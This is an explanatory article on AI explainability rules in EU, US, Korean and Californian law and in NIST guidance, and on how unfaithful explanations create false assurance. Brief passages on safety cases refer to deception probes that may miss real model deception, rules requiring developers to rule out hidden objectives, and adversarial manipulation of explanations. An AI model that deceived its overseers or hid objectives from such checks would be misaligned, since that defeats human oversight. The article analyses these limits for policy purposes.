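# Interpretability and explainability requirements in AI policy, and the risk of false assurance

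## What do interpretability and explainability mean, and when is assurance false?

Interpretability and explainability requirements oblige the makers or users of an AI system to account for how it works. They appear in consumer-credit law, data-protection law, technical standards and the safety policies that AI companies write for their most capable models. They are meant to protect people. A person who knows why a bank refused her a loan can correct an error or contest the decision, and an inspector who can see how a model reaches its outputs may find a fault that ordinary testing missed. Critics worry that such rules can also produce unreliable explanations, leaving people more confident in a system than they should be.

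Explainability is the ability to give a person an account of how or why a system produced an output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a system's workings or the meaning of its outputs. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) do in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

A bank's refusal of a loan illustrates most of the ideas involved. The bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers and uses it to score new applicants based on their details. In an example from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under EU data-protection law, the model gives one applicant 0.68 for "bad credit" and 0.32 for "good credit". The bank declines the loan because the "bad credit" score is higher. The question is then why the model produced a score of 0.68.

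### Reading a model and explaining one

Some models are simple enough that the bank could answer by handing over the model itself. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran a public challenge to build explainable models from real applications for home-equity credit. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes one entry that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Another entry, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), worked like a points table, and a patient applicant could check the arithmetic. A poor rating from an outside credit bureau, for example, adds 1.799 points towards default, and the points never rise as the rating improves.

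A neural network, or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees, has no such table, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes the usual approach as explaining the model through a simpler one that approximates it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that an approximation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and that one that agreed completely would make the original redundant. She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful columns. The FICO results fit that claim fairly well, but they provide little evidence about models that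 work on free text or images. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that someone still has to test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model works across all applicants, as the points table does, while a local explanation covers one decision. "Too many open accounts" is a local explanation, and Chen and colleagues note that the same model might approve somebody else with the same number of accounts. The reason can still be true, since the rest of the two files may differ, but an applicant who closes two accounts because of it could well be refused again. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that the common explanation methods describe why a model rated someone high-risk, but not which changes would be enough to change that rating. Local reasons can also conflict.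 *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper by Chen, Lin and colleagues, gives the example of a consumer whose credit-score notice lists her low use of credit as a strength and her having too few accounts as a weakness.

For policy, the most important distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful even when it predicts the model's decisions very well. Rudin gives the example of a model that forecasts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in her data, so a simple stand-in model could reproduce most of the forecasts from race alone. It would then give race as the reason for a forecast, even though the original model never used race.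 In the bank's case, the more likely problem is a reason that sounds sensible, such as a high ratio of debt to income, when the model in fact relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst combination when legal consequences depend on the explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't show that it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because their judgement measures plausibility. Better decisions by the people who receive the explanation can't show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, though the highlights reflect nothing about the model's reasoning. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model, for example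 by deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks highest to see whether the score changes, or scrambling the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the underlying condition that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Even then, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which kinds of input.

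### Five methods

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The best-known version, SHAP, is based on the theory of dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the worked case, it divides the gap between the average score for "bad credit", 0.30, and the applicant's score, 0.68. Suppose that only debt and missed payments matter (the intermediate numbers are invented). If debt is filled in first, the score rises to 0.40, and missed payments then raise it to 0.68. In the other order, missed payments raise it to 0.50 and debt adds the rest. Debt therefore adds 0.10 or 0.18, and missed payments add 0.28 or 0.20. SHAP reports the averages, 0.14 and 0.24, which sum to the whole gap of 0.38. With more inputs, the share of input j is the average of f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) over all orders, where S is the set of inputs filled in before j and f is the resulting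 score. The shares explain only the comparison that the bank chose, even though their exact sum looks reassuring. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the refused applicant with applicants who passed, instead of with an average, and does not check whether the hypothetical applicants that the calculation creates by combining values from both are plausible. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model to the bank model's outputs for slightly altered copies of the applicant's file.

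The remaining methods are easier to understand if the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) already tries something like this, prompting language models for default probabilities on financial data. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal computations. It usually requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations, whereas behavioural evidence, such as test scores or the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), comes from outputs alone.

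A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether they represent some property. The bank could collect activations from several thousand files, label each file by whether the applicant was born abroad, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new files, the information is present in the model, but the refusal may not have depended on it, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use for a given decision. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, since the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

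Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a property to look for. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which can be active at once. Each of these units is a candidate concept; one might activate on mentions of missed rent, for example. A person or another model reads the passages that activate a unit and writes a label for it, which is a guess until someone tests it.

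Activation patching tests whether a value inside a model helps cause its output. A researcher runs the model on an application it refused and on a nearly identical one it approved, copies a single internal value from the approved run into the refused one, and lets the computation finish. If the refusal turns into an approval, that value played a causal role in the difference between the two outcomes. The finding is established only for that pair until someone repeats the test on others. A null result is hard to interpret because the network may reach the same answer by another path.

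Finally, the bank could ask the language model to write out its reasons. This takes little effort, needs no white-box access and produces the most readable account. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound right over ones that reflect the computation. It also argues that existing tests can expose particular unfaithful explanations, but that how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. The credit-risk study computes SHAP values for its language models to compare with their stated reasons. But SHAP is itself a post-hoc method, so agreement would be little more than corroboration.

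### When assurance is false

Developers of advanced AI increasingly gather such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The main claim might be that a model won't assist a cyberattack when deployed behind certain filters. Narrower claims, each with its own tests, support it. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a piece of evidence. For instance, the doubt might be that a probe for deception, trained on staged examples, misses real deception.

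False assurance is confidence in a system's safety or fairness that exceeds what the evidence supports. Assurance can be false even if the system is safe and fair. Suppose a bank's directors see no bar marked "ethnicity" in a model's SHAP charts and conclude that the model treats ethnic groups alike. Even if they are right, their assurance is false, because ethnicity was never an input and the charts could not have shown such a bar, whatever the model did with postcodes.

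Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the step from evidence to claim. They add, "Fragility is not falsehood." Fragility is closely related to false assurance, but false assurance also requires someone to believe the claim too strongly. A regulator who knows that a claim is fragile and discounts it accordingly has therefore not been misled.

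In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Chung, Chung and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued early and directly that policy itself creates false assurance. They warn that AI governance risks becoming a "vacuous 'box-ticking' exercise" unless governments deal with the technical limits of explanation. Much of the paper lists ways explanations go wrong. When the group added faint noise to an image of a handwritten 3, the classifier still recognised the digit with high confidence, but LIME's account of which pixels mattered varied substantially. Attackers can deliberately alter an explanation with changes too small to see. Explanations may also leave out too much or become outdated as the population changes, and people readily assume that a model reasons as they do. The group also examined commercial products and found one vendor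 whose documentation promised "explainability" at length, while its programming reference showed that the underlying method was LIME.

This is good evidence that the methods are unreliable and that some sellers are not open about it. It is much weaker evidence about governance. The market survey names two companies, and the paper doesn't study firms subject to an explanation requirement or the regulators who supervise them, so the box-ticking charge was a prediction in 2024.

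Some of its legal premises have also changed. Chung and colleagues criticize the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act for its "deafening" silence on explainability. The final Act, however, gives people adversely affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the Commission's *Article 86* page (current to 27 July 2026). Chung and colleagues saw the proposed AI Liability Directive as potentially the strongest source of a right to explanation. It would have made courts presume in some cases that an AI system caused the claimant's harm, which would have given companies a reason to document even low-risk models. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US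 executive order that Chung and colleagues discuss. Their other two supports, EU data-protection law and US credit law, still impose duties to explain decisions. The complaint about silence no longer holds, and the forecast that explanation would become a de facto duty for every AI system in the EU has lost its strongest support. The complaint about missing thresholds still applies to Article 86, which contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

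### Two routes to false assurance

Chung and colleagues treat two different mechanisms as one. The first is box-ticking compliance, which means meeting the letter of a requirement with a document or procedure that doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a bank generates a list of reasons for each refusal, an examiner confirms that the list exists, and nobody compares it with the model. This can happen even when excellent methods are available. Evidence of it would include explanations that stay the same after the bank changes the model, supervisors who accept notices without testing them, and applicants who fix the problem listed in the notice and are refused again for the same reason. It would count against this account if the work of explaining led a bank to find and repair a fault, or if a supervisor rejected an explanation as unfaithful.

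Interviews in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) give mixed evidence. One finance professional said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly", which makes it sound like a formality. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval. That could also describe a formality, but a requirement that keeps opaque models out of lending has an effect, whatever the applicant learns from her letter. Neither comment establishes whether anyone checks the explanations against the models.

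The second mechanism is the wording of the requirement. A law or policy can require that people be able to interpret a system, or that a developer rule out hidden objectives, in terms that imply a working method of inspection. Readers then assume that someone has inspected the system. This can happen even when every firm complies in good faith with the best tool it can find. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish legal sufficiency, which a company may achieve through self-attestation, from whether an independent party could verify the claim. Confirming this mechanism would take both a text that requires a property for which outsiders have no validated test and signs that officials, courts or the public treat compliance as proof of that property. The second is necessary because loose wording misleads nobody if its readers discount it. A validated method that outsiders can run would refute the charge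 of false assurance for that property, as would a text that states plainly how little its accepted evidence can establish.

The literature is divided on the first of those findings. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who expect compliance with the AI Act to be difficult or even impossible to measure, partly because the field has no agreed benchmarks for interpretability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores explanation methods against the Act's provisions and finds that those with strong faithfulness and robustness repeatedly score near the top. This suggests that engineers can give the legal wording some technical meaning, but the researchers devised the scale themselves and say that a high score does not guarantee compliance.

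## What must people be told about automated decisions?

A refused loan applicant's right to an explanation depends on where she lives. In the United States, the lender must give her its main reasons, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. In the European Union, she usually has to ask, and what she must be told depends on how much of the decision was automated. EU law also requires the makers of some AI systems to explain them to regulators and to the businesses that use them, but this helps the applicant only indirectly. Two of these regimes nearly require an explanation to reflect how the model actually reached its decision, but neither specifies how to check this.

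### The GDPR and the "right to explanation"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller that makes significant decisions about people by purely automated means must tell them so when it collects their data, or within a month if it obtained the data elsewhere. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person request the same information later, including after a decision, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

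Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not include an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, in the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

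Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Sceptics pointed out that a controller provides the Article 13 and 14 information before it has decided anything, so the information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same wording, so they concluded that it has the same meaning. On that view, the applicant could learn how the bank's scoring works but not why she scored 0.68. Defenders of the right replied that information is meaningful only if she can use it, and that she can't sensibly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

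The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the dispute with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned down a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't meaningful information. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the bureau had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing further.

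CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the bureau had to give her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said the bureau should provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

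The CJEU did not go that far. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, and that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

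Such an answer might be that the model would have approved her if she had owed €2,000 less. She could not learn this from a list of SHAP shares. A controller that sends such a list may still satisfy a national court, because the judges offered their suggestion only as one possibility.

The phrase "actually applied" requires the explanation to be accurate, so an account of some other process, however sensible, would not be enough. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it, and warned that controllers could otherwise supply false information and make the right useless. The CJEU answered this together with the broader question of what an explanation must contain, and did not grant a right to verify the explanation. It noted that she can check her own personal data under another part of Article 15, and that the bureau must explain why the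 result it sent her differed from the profile behind the refusal. Somebody who receives a false but consistent explanation would have much less evidence to challenge it than CK, who could point to this contradiction.

A controller that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Even without such a claim, data-protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, so they can compare an explanation with the model, though nothing obliges them to do so routinely.

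The right to an explanation is firmly established only for solely automated decisions, but that category is broader than it sounds. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* builds on the CJEU's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. Under *SCHUFA*, a credit score counts as the automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The bureau that calculates the score can then owe the explanation, even though the bank sends the refusal. A bank whose staff examine each file and depart from the score when they disagree with it may have no duty to explain.

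### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and if it builds the model itself, it is also the provider. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and decisions about public benefits. Four provisions on these systems concern explanation, but an applicant can invoke only one of them.

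Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act defines neither interpretability nor explainability, and the article concerns the output rather than the model's workings. A loan officer can interpret a score of 0.68 in one useful sense if she knows from the instructions that about 68 in 100 applicants with that score default, but she may still not know why this applicant received it. The instructions must also describe any features of the system that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such features may have little to report.

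Article 14 requires human oversight, and paragraph 4(c) requires that overseers be able "to correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. "Correctly" describes how the overseer reads the output, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. An overseer could read a SHAP chart exactly as its designers intended even if the chart misrepresented the model. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but this refers to the system's performance, such as how well the bank's model predicts default.

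Annex IV sets out the technical file that the provider must prepare for the authorities before it sells the system. The file covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for and how much each parameter matters. It must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. An inspector could learn a great deal from this file, but no outside body has to approve it before a credit model goes on sale, because outside certification bodies have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems. Small companies may use a simplified form, and a 2026 amendment extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

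Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right to ask for an explanation if a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover safety components of critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", but the article sets no deadline for doing so. The quoted wording refers to the decision and doesn't necessarily cover the model, so a bank might explain that it combined a model's score with an income check and a fixed cut-off, and argue that this was sufficient.

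The European Parliament added Article 86 of the AI Act late in the negotiations. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had a counterpart, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. Its drafters deliberately made it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, to cover cases in which a human formally decides but relies on the system. The *SCHUFA* ruling then removed much of the need for it. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that legislators can't have intended a right that adds nothing, so they read it as covering any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the outcome. The accompanying recital refers more narrowly to decisions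 that rest mainly on the system's output.

Providers can exempt a system from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the right to explanation then no longer applies. But a deployer can't avoid the right by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for preparation. Otherwise deployers could avoid it whenever they liked.

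Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Because the CJEU found a right to explanation in the GDPR, Article 86 matters mainly for decisions in which a human was meaningfully involved. An applicant may not know whether that was true of her decision, so she would be wise to invoke both Article 86 and the GDPR.

### Did Article 86 move with the rest?

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities.

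The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14 and the duty to prepare the Annex IV file. The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 still holds for all provisions without their own date. The right to explanation therefore formally applies already, more than a year before the duties that would help a bank fulfil it.

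It is less clear whether any bank owes such an explanation today. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in a delayed section. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 too, since they chose so precisely which sections to delay.

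The transitional rule in Article 111(2) gives the bank a second argument. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly after that date. The phrase is ambiguous because different parts of Chapter III apply from different dates. If it means December 2027, a literal reading would exempt every credit model now in use from Article 86 until its design changes significantly. A recital to the Omnibus extends the exemption to new units of the same type and model. Public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. For now, an applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR.

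Penalties for ignoring Article 86 are also uncertain. The Act's main list of offences, which carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, covers breaches of providers' and deployers' duties under other articles. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that Article 86 is not on the list. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the consequences may differ from country to country. The Act also provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, but it has no equivalent EU-wide fine for giving an applicant a misleading explanation.

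The European Union closed part of this gap for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, chiefly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine infringements of any provision that applies to these systems, including provisions missing from the main list. Other complaints go to national market surveillance authorities. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of member states had even notified the Commission of their contact points.

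### Specific reasons in US credit law

The US duty is older and simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a creditor that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving it. The notice must include the reasons or a statement that she can request them. If she requests them within 60 days, the creditor has another 30 days to supply them. The applicant doesn't need to know that a model was involved.

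Under Section 1002.9(b)(2), a creditor's statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. It is not enough to cite internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank in the example therefore can't write only that its model rated her 0.68 for "bad credit".

The official interpretations that accompany the regulation require more than any of the European texts. The reasons a creditor gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the creditor used a scoring system, it can list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would find it odd. The interpretations add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

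This is a standard of faithfulness, but a narrower one than it seems. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. The interpretations also let the creditor choose how to select the reasons, and give two acceptable methods as examples. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants.

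These methods can produce different letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has 20 points for debt and 10 for the age of her accounts. People who just passed average 30 and 14, and all applicants average 32 and 25. Compared with people who just passed, she falls short by 10 points on debt and 4 on account age, so debt ranks first. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 12 and 15, so account age ranks first. Both letters describe factors that the system scored, and both methods are acceptable. The examples assume a points table, but a model without one needs a post-hoc method to rank the factors, and the regulation contains no test of whether that method ranked them correctly.

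The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor may not use an algorithm too complex for the creditor to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form is not enough if that item isn't the real reason. The bureau can withdraw these circulars without the public consultation it needs to change a regulation. Withdrawal could affect how actively the bureau enforces the rule, but it would not change lenders' duty, because the statute, the regulation and the official interpretations contain no exception for complex models.

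An applicant can also sue for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, with a separate cap for class actions. But to show that the stated reasons were not the real ones, she would generally need evidence about the model that only the lender holds.

### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes loan screening and recruitment. Under Article 34, businesses that develop or offer such systems must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They have to do this only as far as is technically feasible. A Korean business may therefore be able to cite the limits of current methods, whereas in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the complexity of the system did not relieve the controller of its duty. The Korean rule better reflects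 what the methods can do, but it also requires the least explanation for the systems that are hardest to explain.

Under the Act's general principles, affected people should also be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation, again within technical and reasonable limits. Korea's Personal Information Protection Act separately gives people the right to request an explanation of fully automated decisions. Sanctions under the AI Basic Act are light. A business that defies a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

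California's privacy regulator has issued rules on the use of automated decision-making technology in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must notify consumers before using it and, on request, explain in plain language how the system processed their information to produce its output and how the business used that output. The rules won't cover much bank lending, because the underlying privacy act exempts data already covered by federal financial-privacy law.

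The Californian rules also let businesses leave trade secrets out of the explanation. An EU controller that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which can check whether the secret is genuine.

### The duties compared

| Provision | Who owes whom | Content | Timing | Test of accuracy | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller to the person | Logic involved, significance and likely consequences | On collecting the data, or within a month if they come from elsewhere | None | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; compensation |
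| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person who asks | Procedure and principles applied to her data | One month from the request, extendable by two | Must describe what the controller "actually applied"; no set check | As above |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14(4)(c) | Provider to deployer and its overseers | Design and instructions that let them interpret outputs | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Overseers must be able to interpret "correctly"; no test of the tools | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
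| AI Act, Annex IV | Provider to authorities | General logic, design choices, role of parameters | Before sale, from the same dates | None for explanations | As above |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | System's role and main elements of the decision | On request, with no deadline; formally since 2 August 2026 | None | National penalties; AI Office fines for systems it supervises |
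| Regulation B, section 1002.9(b)(2) | Creditor to applicant | Specific principal reasons | 30 days from a completed application, or 30 days from a request for reasons | Must accurately describe factors actually scored; creditor chooses the method | Actual damages; punitive damages up to $10,000 for an individual |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | AI business, under a plan it prepares itself | Result, main criteria, outline of training data | Since 22 January 2026 | None; applies as far as technically feasible | Up to 30 million won for defying a corrective order, after a grace period |
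| California, automated-decision rules | Business to consumer | How the system produced its output and how the business used it | Notice before use; reply within 45 days, extendable once; existing users from 1 January 2027 | None | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments |

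## What do NIST and ISO standards ask for?

Legislators often leave technical detail to standards bodies, so a standard would be the natural place to require what the laws on automated decisions lack, a check that explanations are accurate. None of the main standards requires a bank to pass such a check. The closest is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. NIST recommends that explanations reflect how a system actually reached its output and describes ways to test this, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish an AI standard that companies can be certified against, but certification covers how a company manages its AI, not whether its explanations are accurate.

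### How explainability joined the list

NIST began listing the properties of trustworthy AI after a 2019 executive order directed it to plan the government's work on AI standards. According to *Nist Solicits Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a legal note, NIST's plan that August named seven: explainability, accuracy, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. By October 2021 the list had eight properties, and NIST wrote a discussion draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), to put them in context.

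The current list comes from version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The list, set out in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), again has seven entries, including "explainable and interpretable".

The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021, IR 8312) traces the demand for explanations to two sources. Some laws require reasons for decisions, and people may not trust a system that can't give any, which could slow its adoption. Trust alone is a weak basis for a safeguard, because a plausible but inaccurate explanation can also earn it.

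An organisation can call its system explainable without anyone's approval. NIST does not certify explainability, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended purpose. Researchers who study neural networks tend to reverse the terms, using "interpretability" for the study of mechanisms. In the bank's case, NIST's explainability would cover how the model turned an applicant's file into a score of 0.68 for "bad credit". Interpretability would cover why she got that score and what it means for her loan. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a true account of why she got the score depends on how the model computed it.

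The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each consisting of outcomes that an organisation should aim for. Under Measure 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. A companion Playbook suggests how to do this. The relevant part, NIST's *Measure*, is more demanding than the outcome itself. It recommends readable models, such as decision trees, where possible. It also warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems, and suggests testing them for fidelity (roughly, faithfulness), consistency, robustness and resistance to manipulation. For Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability, the Playbook suggests testing explanations on the people affected by the decisions and tracking how often staff override the system.

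A bank can adopt the framework without running any of these tests, because the Playbook contains only suggestions. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document any characteristic they will not or cannot measure. A bank that wrote "we have not tested whether our SHAP charts match the model" would show an examiner what to investigate first. But Measure 1.1 applies to whole characteristics, such as explainability, so a bank could survey its loan officers, record explainability as measured, and never mention faithfulness.

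NIST also accepts that explainability may have to give way to other aims. An organisation may have to choose between interpretability and predictive accuracy, or between interpretability and privacy. NIST says analysis can measure such a trade-off but can't resolve it, because the right choice depends on the values at stake. The organisation should make its choice openly and be able to justify it. NIST describes accurate but opaque systems as undesirable, so a bank can't cite the framework as blanket permission for opacity. But the bank can still choose an opaque model for a gain in accuracy and record its reasons. That gain may be small, as it was in the FICO challenge.

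NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns explainability directly. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, found no published version 1.1 by March 2026 and reported that the four functions would stay. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version tailored to critical infrastructure. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework. When it published version 1.0, it expected to formally review the framework by 2028.

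### The four principles of IR 8312

NIST's report on explainable AI contains the clearest demand for faithfulness in any of these documents. Phillips and colleagues accept that not every system needs to be explainable, and their four principles apply to systems that are intended or required to be.

The first principle, "explanation", requires only that the system supply evidence or reasons for its output or process. Phillips and colleagues deliberately exclude quality from this principle, so the reasons may be wrong or unintelligible. A bank that attached the same vague sentence to every refusal would arguably comply.

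The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. An explanation that a developer understands may not make sense to an applicant, so no single test suits everyone. Researchers measure understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, or by testing whether the explanation helps them do a task faster or more accurately. More detail doesn't always help. In an experiment with models of house prices, participants predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them.

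Phillips and colleagues distinguish "explanation accuracy", the principle that corresponds to faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision. The bank's model might correctly predict that an applicant will default while the explanation gives the wrong reason. Phillips and colleagues also state that a system can satisfy the first two principles with an explanation that doesn't reflect how the system works.

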